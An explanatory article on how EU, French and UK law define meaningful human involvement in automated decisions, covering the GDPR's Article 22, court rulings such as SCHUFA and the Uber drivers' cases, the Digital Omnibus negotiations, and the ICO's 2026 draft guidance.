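# Legal definitions of human oversight and transfer of automated decisions to human reviewers

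## What counts as an automated decision, and where the law puts a person

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, such as whether a bank grants a loan, an agency pays a benefit or an employer invites an applicant to interview. Human oversight means that a person checks a result before it takes effect, reconsiders it afterwards or takes the case over from the software. In the 1970s legislators began to allow some automated decisions only if they had such oversight. They have since defined it in quite different ways, so a clerk's work may satisfy one definition but fall well short of another.

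Most of the rules concern a significant decision, meaning one with legal or comparably serious effects on a person, such as refusal of credit, work or benefits. Colorado's legislators call this a "consequential decision". Many of the duties fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses a system to make or support decisions, as distinct from the developer, who built it. The term for the software in California's privacy regulations and in Colorado law is automated decision-making technology, or ADMT.

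### Deciding, scoring and recommending

Some software makes decisions on its own. A cash machine, for example, refuses a withdrawal above the customer's limit without involving anyone at the bank. More often, software produces a score, a ranking or a recommendation, which a person can use to make a decision. A score is a number, such as the estimated chance that a borrower will default. A ranking puts people or things in order, such as job applicants. A recommendation proposes an outcome and leaves someone to adopt it.

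In practice, the distinction depends on what people do with the output. If a bank's staff refuse every applicant who scores below 600, the score determines the outcome, whatever the bank calls it. In *Minding the machine*, an analysis of the EU rule then in force, Bygrave (2000) treated a process as a decision if it binds the decision-maker to some degree, so that they are likely to act on it. Labelling such a process a plan or advice does not exempt it from the rule.

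A solely automated decision is one with no human involvement that the law counts as real. Human involvement here means a person's part in the decision before it takes effect, and nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what counts as real. Bygrave rejected the strictest reading of "solely" because people write every program, so the rule would cover no decisions and have no practical effect. He considers a decision solely automated when no person actively exercises real influence on the outcome. That includes a decision that is formally an employee's, if nobody actively assessed the machine's result first.

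A person who signs off an automated output without independently assessing it is doing what is usually called token review. This can result from laziness, time pressure or automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Researchers have studied automation bias in experiments.

*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) describes a split among legal commentators over whether a person's signature is enough to make a decision a human one. Some would disregard a human who lacks the competence to judge the case or has no actual influence on it, so they would treat the decision as automated. Others stress that the human remains accountable even then, so the decision is still a human one. The second view keeps a named person responsible, but it also lets an organisation avoid the rules by paying someone to press a button,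 which is hard to reconcile with having the rules at all.

### Five roles for a person

Human involvement can serve as a **threshold**, where enough of it exempts a decision from the rules. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, covers only a decision "based solely on automated processing". If a loan officer weighs each file and treats the automated score as one item among several, the bank's decisions fall outside that article. A threshold therefore gives the deployer a reason to put a person into the process, but to spend as little on that person as the law allows.

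The law can instead provide human review as a **remedy**, in which a person reconsiders the decision after it is made, usually at the request of the one affected. For example, software refuses a loan at once, the applicant objects, and an employee then reviews the file from scratch. Few cases reach the reviewer, so the review can be thorough, but it does nothing for applicants who never learn that they could ask for it or who have given up.

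Under a **design duty**, the developer or deployer must set up the system so that people can oversee it. A hospital's warning software, for example, might have to show nurses the readings behind each alarm and let them switch it off. The duty need not require anyone to review a particular patient's case. Djeffal argues that Article 22 works partly in this way, as what he calls a law-by-design obligation. On this reading, whoever builds or adopts a decision system must work people's rights and interests into its design, rather than apply a fixed list of safeguards afterwards. He acknowledges that this reading has had little recognition.

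A **handover** is the transfer of a case or task from the system to a person, and either the system or a rule may trigger it. A benefits agency might let software grant straightforward claims but send every claim with contradictory documents to a caseworker. The limit on what the software may handle is a scope condition. Whoever writes a scope condition must also provide a fallback, which is what happens when the system cannot or may not continue. The fallback could be a staffed telephone line for the agency, or a safe stop for a self-driving car whose driver does not respond.

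Finally, a **reserved decision** is one that the law allows only a person, or only a licensed professional, to take, such as sentencing a defendant. French legislators went further than this when they revised their data protection law in 2018. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018), proposed by the rapporteur and adopted by the committee, barred any court decision that assesses a person's behaviour from being based on automated processing meant to evaluate that person's personality. Under that wording, a judge who reads such a profile and then decides alone could still breach the rule.

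Lawmakers combine these roles freely, and one employee can fill several. In France, the 2018 amendment restated a forty-year-old rule on the judge's role.

### The French law of 1978

In early 1974 the French public learned of SAFARI, a government project to link all public files on citizens through a single identifier. After a public outcry, the prime minister forbade new connections between files without his authorisation, and a decree of November 1974 gave a commission six months to propose safeguards. The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) found few violations of liberty by computer, but its members worried about what would come later. Some of what they wrote about human decision-makers still applies.

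The commission started from a concern about the computer's reputation for never making mistakes. A computer can detect contradictions in its data, but it cannot be surprised by false data or by biased reasoning that is logically consistent. Its results will still carry authority, and the people who use them will generally have an interest in invoking that authority. The commission therefore accepted computing as a way to inform and prepare a decision, provided that a person effectively exercised judgment before deciding. It made an exception for decisions that had to be automatic.

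The commission also saw how such judgment could fail when officials used computer models for complex planning decisions. It observed that the responsible official usually cannot analyse the model and has only common sense with which to challenge an impressive scientific apparatus, so power passes in practice to the specialists who built the model. The members said that officials should never rely on a model's conclusions alone and that its builders should disclose their data and every step of their reasoning. They also wanted records of the data and processing kept so that people could dispute the "truths" that came out of computers. Much of this amounts to a design duty, which the commission proposed decades before legislators used the phrase "human oversight".

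The government's draft bill of August 1976, which Djeffal reprints, was short. No judicial or administrative decision involving an assessment of human behaviour could have automated processing as its sole basis. Parliament changed it a good deal. Article 2 of the final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), has one paragraph for courts and another for everybody else:

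- No court decision involving an assessment of human behaviour may have as its basis automated processing that defines the profile or personality of the person concerned.
- No administrative or private decision of that kind may have such processing as its *sole* basis.

The two rules differ by one word, *seul* ("sole"). An employer or a ministry could use a computer profile as long as something else also supported the decision, whereas a court could not base a decision on one at all. Djeffal describes Parliament's changes as a substantial widening, since they brought in private bodies and barred courts from using even software that merely supports a decision. The changes did widen the rule in these ways, but they also narrowed it by adding the words about "profile or personality", because the 1976 draft had covered automated processing of any information.

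Article 3 added a right for people to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results are invoked against them. It does not guarantee that a human will hear the challenge. The law took effect as Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978, and a later Assemblée nationale report traces it to the same two causes, the alarm over interconnected files and the commission's work.

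Automated decisions hardly existed when they were barred, and Djeffal finds the reasons for the bar in a 1977 Senate report. The senators had heard of "crime coefficients" in the United States. They feared that decisions would lose their humane character, though they conceded that human decisions are fallible too. They also expected a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", above all where a machine's decision involved interpreting the law.

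### Article 15 of the 1995 Directive

Few countries copied the French rule, and the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention did not address the subject. The idea spread only when the European Commission included it in a 1990 proposal for a directive, a law that member states must write into their own legislation. The proposal followed the French wording closely.

The Commission gave two reasons, which Bygrave quotes. In 1990 it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, which they can't do if a powerful institution decides solely on the basis of their "data shadow". In 1992, with its amended draft, it added that a human decision-maker may give a computer's result too much weight, and so abdicate responsibility, because the result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character".

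These are different worries, and the rule addresses them unevenly. A chance to be heard helps someone who was shut out of a decision. The 1992 worry, however, is about a human who is already involved but defers to the machine. A rule limited to solely automated decisions does not cover that case unless "solely" includes decisions where an official never really assesses the result. Without this reading, which is Bygrave's, the directive would leave out the danger its drafters described.

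Article 15, as adopted in 1995, gave every person a right "not to be subject to a decision" that met four conditions:

1. There is a decision.
2. It produces legal effects for the person or significantly affects them.
3. It rests solely on automated processing of data.
4. The processing aims to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

The cash machine does not meet the last condition, because checking a limit does not evaluate anyone's character. A computerised psychological test that eliminates job applicants does meet it. Bygrave thought such a test could count as significant even if none of the applicants got a job, since a decision can seriously affect a person without changing their situation.

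The rule had exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorised. The European Parliament had also wanted an exception for consent, but the Commission rejected it. Under the contract exception, a lender could approve an application by machine, but to refuse one by machine it needed suitable safeguards, "such as arrangements allowing him to put his point of view". This wording does not mention a human reviewer. An express right "to obtain human intervention" came only with the GDPR.

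Article 15 was also weaker in practice than it looks. Bygrave pointed out that member states could implement it either as a prohibition or as a right to object, and that under a right to object, the automated decision stood until someone objected. In his view, even a successful objection only obliged the organisation to review its criteria critically, not to change them.

The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, notes that the GDPR's rule descends from the directive, and before that from the French law, though it can look like a response to today's algorithms. The rule's central phrase comes from people who were imagining automated decisions more than observing them, which may be why they never specified how much a human has to do.

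### An invented lender

In a hypothetical case, a lender's software scores 1,000 loan applications and recommends refusing 300. A clerk reviews those 300 and may change any result, but sees only the score. The clerk spends about 20 seconds on each refusal (100 minutes in all) and reverses 3, or 1%.

The lender can argue that an employee with full authority decided every refusal, and that three people have loans as a result. An applicant among the other 297 can reply that the clerk had nothing to assess. A score does not show whether the software confused two people with the same name or counted a repaid debt as still open. Bygrave's reading of "solely" favours the applicant, but the point is arguable because the clerk had some influence on the process by reversing three refusals, even if that did nothing for the 297.

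The 1% reversal rate alone doesn't show how many errors the clerk missed. If a careful study of all 300 files would overturn 4 refusals, the clerk may have caught nearly every error. If it would overturn 60, the clerk missed at least 57. Only an independent review of the files could distinguish these cases, because the reversal rate is the same in both.

The clerk's legal role depends on the facts of the example. If the clerk reviewed only the files of applicants who complained, the review would be a remedy. If a rule required the software to refer every applicant with a short credit history to the clerk, the referral would be a handover. A duty to show the clerk more than a bare score would be a design requirement.

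Whatever the clerk's role, a definition of it has to specify whether the clerk must know how the score arises and how often it is wrong, or just the lender's own policy. It also has to specify what the clerk must see besides the score, and what the clerk must do with it in those 20 seconds, or in however many minutes the task needs. It has to establish whether the clerk can change the result alone or only pass a doubt to someone else, and whether the clerk acts before the refusal takes effect or after the applicant complains. Finally, it has to place the burden of proving any of this on either the lender, which holds the records, or the applicant, who has never seen the clerk's screen.

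## The GDPR: Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, applicable since May 2018, kept the 1995 directive's right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. As a regulation, the GDPR applies directly in every member state, so national legislators no longer choose how to implement this right. The drafters dropped the requirement that the processing evaluate someone's personal aspects, and added an exception for consent and an express right to human intervention. They did not define "solely" in the phrase "based solely on automated processing", and most of the later disputes concern either that word or the word "decision".

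### The rule, its exceptions and its safeguards

The GDPR keeps the directive's other three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must produce legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A cash machine's refusal probably still falls outside the rule, but now because its effect on the person is too small. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

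If all three conditions hold, the controller may go ahead only under an exception. (The controller is the organisation that decides why and how it uses personal data, here usually the deployer.) There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

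Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, the legislature chooses the safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

Article 22 thus makes human involvement both the test for whether it applies and a remedy when it does, which has an odd result. If a loan officer gives each file a limited but genuine review, the bank's decisions fall outside Article 22. An applicant the officer refuses then has no right under the article to a second review, while an applicant refused by the machine alone has a right to a human one.

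### What regulators count as human involvement

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), known as WP251, contain the test that European regulators use. The Working Party was an advisory body of national data protection authorities. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed the guidelines in 2018. The Working Party wrote that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies machine-made profiles without actually influencing the result does not count as oversight.

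The Working Party also gave an example of a decision that is not solely automated, in which a system produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes account of other factors before deciding. The other factors seem to be what matters, because they give the reviewer something to assess the output against. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, adds that the human part must be active, with a certain degree of relevance and capacity. Controllers should also record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing.

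Authority is the easiest element to arrange, since a manager can grant it in a job description, but the people who hold it may be unable to use it. *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, summarises a report that addresses this problem by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into categories. Advisers had formal authority to override it but were often unable to because of heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation.

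Human intervention as a remedy must meet much the same standard as the human involvement that takes a system outside Article 22. The Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator in Britain, compared the two in guidance on AI. Britain has since rewritten its own version of Article 22. Under the guidance, a reviewer providing the remedy also needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person has added. However, this intervention is needed only case by case, whereas the involvement that takes a system outside Article 22 must be present in every decision.

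WP251 does not specify a minimum time per case, an expected rate of reversals, or how well a reviewer must understand the software. The Dutch data protection authority was still working from it in March 2025, when it held its *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) on the ground that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

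SCHUFA is a German credit information agency. It calculates the probability that a person will meet future payment commitments and passes this score to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the case after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the data behind the score and asked it to erase entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

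The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ took the commissioner to court. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. On 7 December 2023, the CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that it was, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

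The CJEU interpreted "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score that seriously affects someone. SCHUFA's defence was sensible in that a bank employee can consider the score alongside the applicant's salary and decide for themselves. But if the employee's refusal were the only decision, Article 22 would apply to nobody. Under the CJEU's reading, the calculation is a solely automated decision because nobody at SCHUFA takes part in calculating an individual score. Its effect on the borrower is significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a poor score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The bank employee's later involvement does not prevent Article 22 from applying, because the decision has in effect already been made.

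The judges also considered what would happen if scoring counted as mere preparation for a decision. Someone subject to an automated decision may ask the controller for meaningful information about the logic involved, but SCHUFA would not have to provide it. The bank might have to, but it generally wouldn't have the information, since SCHUFA keeps its method secret even from customers. A borrower could then ask both and never learn why the score was low. The law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* describes this as a gap in protection. This argument is perhaps the stronger half of the judgment, because it does not depend on how one interprets the word "decision".

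Two other parts of the ruling matter for human oversight generally. The CJEU settled whether the rule is a prohibition or a right to object, a question Bygrave had raised about the directive. It is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains. As Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duty to comply also falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. SCHUFA therefore needs its own exception. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that the German provision on scoring was a valid exception, and the CJEU left them to decide.

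The CJEU returned to the right to information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. A human reviewer needs much the same explanation as the customer, although the ruling does not entitle reviewers to one.

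### How strongly is "strongly"?

Critics of SCHUFA focus on its condition. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a German site on constitutional law, found it far from clear that a score is a decision, and noted that the CJEU reached that conclusion by relying on the referring court's description of how banks behave. That description was a finding of fact about a particular practice. Another court might hear evidence from a lender that approves a third of its low scorers, and the CJEU gave no figure for judging whether a third is enough.

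The test also makes the scorer's legal position depend on how its customers use the score. Suppose an agency sells the same score to two banks. One refuses every applicant below a cut-off, while the other uses the score to choose which applicants to telephone. The agency has made an automated decision about the first bank's applicants but apparently not about the second's, though it did the same calculation for both. To know its legal position, the agency would have to keep checking how each customer's staff use the score. It could write limits on reliance into its contracts, but a clause forbidding a bank to rely heavily on the score is not evidence that the bank complies.

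Still, a stricter wording would have been easy to evade. If the CJEU had applied Article 22 only where the bank always follows the score, a few overrides a year would have exempted the agency. The vagueness is partly a result of preventing this. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive addresses the lender's side through a right to human intervention in credit assessments.

### Uber, Ola and the last word

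On 4 April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed human involvement much more directly when it ruled on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which ended their work on the platform. Its software flagged suspicious patterns, but the company said that specialists in a risk team in Kraków had examined the cases and made the decisions themselves. The Amsterdam District Court had accepted this account in 2021.

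The appeal judges, however, found that Uber had not shown enough about what the employees had actually done. It had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had, and the drivers had not been heard before losing their accounts. The judges concluded that the human intervention was not much more than a symbolic act. In the Ola case, they also applied Article 22 to automated profiles, including a score for the probability of driver fraud, and ordered Ola to explain the profiles.

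Uber had trained staff and a dedicated office, but its arrangement failed because it did not provide enough evidence of human involvement. The ruling is most useful for showing that an organisation that relies on human involvement to stay outside Article 22 must be able to prove it. This is reasonable because only the organisation has the records. The platform-work directive has since given platform workers specific rights.

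SCHUFA and the Amsterdam rulings reach similar results through different reasoning. In the Amsterdam cases, human review was part of the decision being examined, so Uber could in principle have won by showing better reviews. In SCHUFA, the CJEU treated an earlier step as the decision, and the habits of the bank's staff mattered only as evidence of how heavily the bank relied on the score.

In December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered both questions in one case. The employment service, AMS, had developed software that estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorts them into three groups, which affect the support they get. Its advisers made the final decision, and a lower court had regarded that as enough to keep the system outside Article 22. The supreme court set that judgment aside. It held that the advisers' formal authority to decide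 was not enough, and that the lower court had to establish how far the computed result in fact determined their choices. The Polish experience suggests that instructions telling advisers to think for themselves are only weak evidence on this point.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would replace the article's opening statement of a person's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a rule allowing such decisions "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applied. The contract exception would also apply regardless of whether the decision could be made with human involvement.

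The first change is smaller than it looks, because "only where" still amounts to a prohibition with exceptions. The second concerns the meaning of "necessary". The Working Party considered that a solely automated decision isn't necessary for a contract if the controller has an effective and less intrusive alternative. It accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applicants for one job might need software to make a shortlist. But a lender can nearly always hire someone to read applications, so on a strict reading the exception would hardly ever cover routine credit decisions. The Commission responded in the proposal's preamble that a human's ability to take the decision should not prevent the controller from automating it. The controller would have to choose the less intrusive method only where several equally effective *automated* methods exist.

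Supporters of the change wanted legal certainty. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a lobbying letter about Germany's position, warned that it would remain unclear whether controllers must consider human decision-making among the alternatives, and that regulators might then continue as before. AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was turning away from a general prohibition to make automated decisions easier. That overstates the first change but fairly describes the second. Once a business no longer has to compare automation with human decision-making, it can meet the necessity test without asking whether its customers would be better off if a person decided.

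The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate. The Council's first draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), is dated 20 February. In March, the digital-rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a leaked compromise text that appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22. Later drafts replaced that text, and in April an explanatory note, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presented a new version of the article. This version keeps the right-based wording and the prohibition with limited exceptions, while the preamble explains that "necessary" does not mean that only a machine could take the decision. The lobbying letter complained that this version was practically the same as the current law.

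The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a further draft of 21 May, has the same structure and explanation in its preamble. It also repeats the safeguards of human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a right to contest the decision. A preamble guides interpretation but cannot override the articles, so moving the point there would give controllers an argument in court but would not guarantee that they win. In June the Presidency's list of its latest adjustments, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), did not include Article 22.

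EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and the European Parliament is expected to have its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). As of December 2026, the 2016 version of Article 22 is therefore still in force.

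None of these drafts defines "solely" or describes what a reviewer has to do. They concern when a machine may decide alone, and leave the test for whether it has done so to WP251 and the courts.

### The invented lender under Article 22

Under WP251, the clerk at the invented lender, who spends 20 seconds on each recommended refusal, has authority because they may change any result. Their competence is unknown. They do not consider all the relevant data, because they see the score without the file behind it. The refusals are therefore very probably solely automated decisions, despite the clerk's three reversals.

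A court following the Amsterdam approach would ask the lender for proof of the clerk's training and of what the clerk considered. The lender's records would show 100 minutes of work and one number per file. If nobody looks at the 700 approvals, they are also solely automated decisions, and they have legal effects because they lead to loan contracts, though few approved applicants complain.

The lender follows 297 of 300 recommendations to refuse (99%), which is close to the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA. If it bought its scores from an agency, the agency would therefore be making automated decisions too, and would need to qualify for an exception and have an explanation ready for applicants.

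The lender could improve the review by giving the clerk the whole file and 15 minutes for each one. Suppose the clerk still reverses only 3, this time because the other 297 really are poor risks. The lender now has a good case that its decisions fall outside Article 22. The agency's position is less clear because the CJEU did not explain whether "draws strongly" refers to how often refusals follow low scores or to why the lender refuses. If frequency is enough, the agency gets no benefit from careful reviewers who happen to agree with the score. If the reason matters, the agency has to prove why reviewers it doesn't employ decided as they did.

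The better review of all 300 refusals takes 75 hours, compared with 100 minutes for the token one. The lender might instead drop the clerk, rely on the contract exception and offer a full review to anyone who asks. If 30 people ask, that takes seven and a half hours. Those 30 would get a better review than any of the 300 applicants gets now, but nobody would look at the other 270 refusals. Under the present law, a regulator could object that a lender that can spare 75 hours of staff time does not need fully automated decisions. The Commission's wording would remove that objection, and the Council's preamble would weaken it.

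## The United Kingdom: the test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR in domestic law when it left the EU, including Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. The new articles define "solely", which EU legislators have never done, and lift the general prohibition on solely automated decisions. In most cases, a British business may therefore make a decision with or without human involvement, but that involvement still determines whether the business owes the individual safeguards afterwards.

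### From prohibition to permission

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The article does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A loan officer who relies on a credit score can still make a real decision, but heavy reliance on profiling makes it harder to show that they contributed anything, because they can't check a prediction about someone's future conduct the way they can check a date or a salary.

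Before the change, a controller needed a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent to automate a significant decision. Now it usually needs only a lawful basis, as it does for any use of personal data. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) that this basis can be legitimate interests, which a business may rely on after weighing its own interests against the individual's. Parliament excluded a separate basis, "recognised legitimate interest", which covers pre-approved public-interest purposes and needs no such weighing. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

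The prohibition remains in Article 22B for special category data, the GDPR's term for sensitive data. A controller may automate a significant decision that uses such data only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision, or if the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law and there is also a substantial public interest. The rule covers decisions based even partly on such data, so if an insurer adds one health question to its model, the whole decision falls under the rule.

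Article 22C requires four safeguards for every solely automated significant decision. Three come from the old article (human intervention, a chance to make representations and a right to contest the decision), and the fourth is information about the decision. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO asks controllers to explain the particular outcome rather than repeat the privacy notice. A refused borrower might need to know which data the lender used, what period they covered and which risk factors the system found. The controller must act on a challenge within one month, or three if the case is complex.

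Ministers can change the reach of these rules by regulation, if both Houses of Parliament approve. Under Article 22D they may declare that specified kinds of case do, or do not, involve meaningful human involvement. They may also add to the four safeguards or set out how controllers must provide them, but they cannot remove any of the four. They could still take decisions outside the safeguards altogether by making a regulation that treats some quick check as meaningful.

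### Police and intelligence services

Sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* apply the same test to law enforcement, except that only adverse effects make a decision significant. The police may also withhold the four safeguards for listed reasons, such as protecting an investigation or national security, if they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. This transfer to a human reviewer is compulsory, and the person affected doesn't have to ask for it. They may not know about it, in which case they can't correct a mistake in the file.

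The intelligence services face a much weaker test, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never did.

### What the ICO expects of a reviewer

The ICO published its draft guidance on 31 March 2026. In the chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it lists what a person should do or have for their involvement to count:

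- They review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome.
- They are able to influence the outcome.
- They have the discretion and authority to change the decision.
- They have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- They take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Most of this list matches WP251, the European guidelines. The ICO also includes the system's logic, which gives at least an outline of how well a reviewer must understand the software. It omits the word "logic", perhaps by accident, from its otherwise similar list for reviewers who provide human intervention after a decision.

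The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, since the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement, because the designers finish their work before the system assesses a particular person. Employees who only enter the data don't count either. The organisation should record what the reviewer did.

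In one of the ICO's examples, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker who has been late a set number of times. A human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which counts as meaningful involvement. In another, a bank's software profiles customers' spending and repayments and decides in real time whether to offer a higher credit limit. There is no meaningful involvement because nobody looks at a case unless the customer objects. Both examples are easy to classify, since the manager can compare the clock records with the employer's rule and the bank has no reviewer to assess. Classification is harder when a reviewer faces a complex score and usually agrees with it.

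The ICO dealt with that case more directly in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers to feel confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. It also warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the output and could not show that they had genuinely assessed it. The 2026 list does not include the point about penalties, although a reviewer who fears being penalised has less discretion than their job description suggests.

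The draft also narrows the word "decision". When a shop's payment system rejects a type of card, it only applies a rule that a person has already set, so the ICO does not regard the rejection as a decision by the system. The same reasoning should not extend to a lender's cut-off score of 600, even though a person chose that number, because the system has to evaluate the applicant to produce the score.

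The ICO's new guidance is still a draft. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May and said in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it would withdraw the old guidance only when the new text was ready. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), its report on online advertising, still listed the new guidance as "forthcoming" on 13 November. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, under regulations that took effect on 12 May. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Automated decision making* (2026), expected the code during 2026.

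### What employers thought their managers were doing

The ICO's evidence on how reviewers work in practice comes from recruitment. For *Recruitment rewired*, it spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. They took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit or investigate them. According to its *Key findings*, it looked at organisations' processes, not outcomes for candidates. The sample is small and self-selected, and employers with something to hide had reason to stay away, which if anything makes the results more worrying.

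Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions. The ICO explains in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement* that the tools typically gave each candidate a "fit" score, and hiring managers were supposed to review the scores and choose who advanced. The ICO concluded that in practice the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers concentrated on the high scorers and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the rest.

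In the ICO's case study, a manager sees every candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green rating. The manager was trained to review everyone, but reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting those candidates. Those rejections are solely automated decisions even though a person clicked the button. The same manager, using the same screen, can therefore make human decisions about some candidates and token ones about others, and here the rejected candidates get the token decisions.

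The volume of applications explains a lot of this. The ICO describes a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 graduate and apprentice posts. Spending fifteen minutes on each application would take one person 2,500 hours, well over a year's work, and employers buy the software to avoid that work. An employer can still involve a person properly in every decision, or it can accept that its decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. DLA Piper considers the first option a high bar and expects many employers to take the second. Most employers had not yet provided the safeguards because they did not think they needed them, but many already had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection.

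### Flexibility now, correction later

The case for the reform is that the old rules discouraged useful automation. According to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the Act was meant to make it easier for firms to innovate responsibly, including by automating decisions. Software can process many applications quickly and consistently, and a business that wants to use it no longer has to argue that automation is necessary or add a token reviewer to avoid a ban.

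The financial gains look small, however. In its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO estimates that about 44,000 businesses make automated decisions and that reading the new guidance would cost each organisation £111. It lists savings of £4.7 million a year in legal advice among the guidance's benefits, though it attributes them to the Act in a footnote. The savings come to about £107 per business per year, so the first year's savings would roughly cover the one-off cost of reading the guidance. Any substantial benefit would have to come from better or cheaper decisions, which the ICO does not quantify.

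The number of users is also doubtful. It rests on a 2024 survey in which 1% of businesses, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making. The ICO infers that the rate is low because many systems keep some human involvement. Its own recruitment findings suggest that businesses also underreport because they mistake automated decisions for decision support.

The main argument against the reform is that the safeguards come too late. All four apply only after a decision is made, and the decision stands while the person affected objects to it. The ICO acknowledges in the impact assessment that individuals, not the organisation, often suffer the consequences of mistakes, such as delay, stress or an interrupted benefit payment. It also reports that 91% of British adults have concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

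How serious the delay is depends on the decision. If a lender reverses a refusal a month later, the borrower may still want the money, but by then an employer may have filled the post, and a claimant may have missed a rent payment. Human intervention also came after the decision under the old contract and consent exceptions, but the reform removed the prohibition that limited how many people faced this delay.

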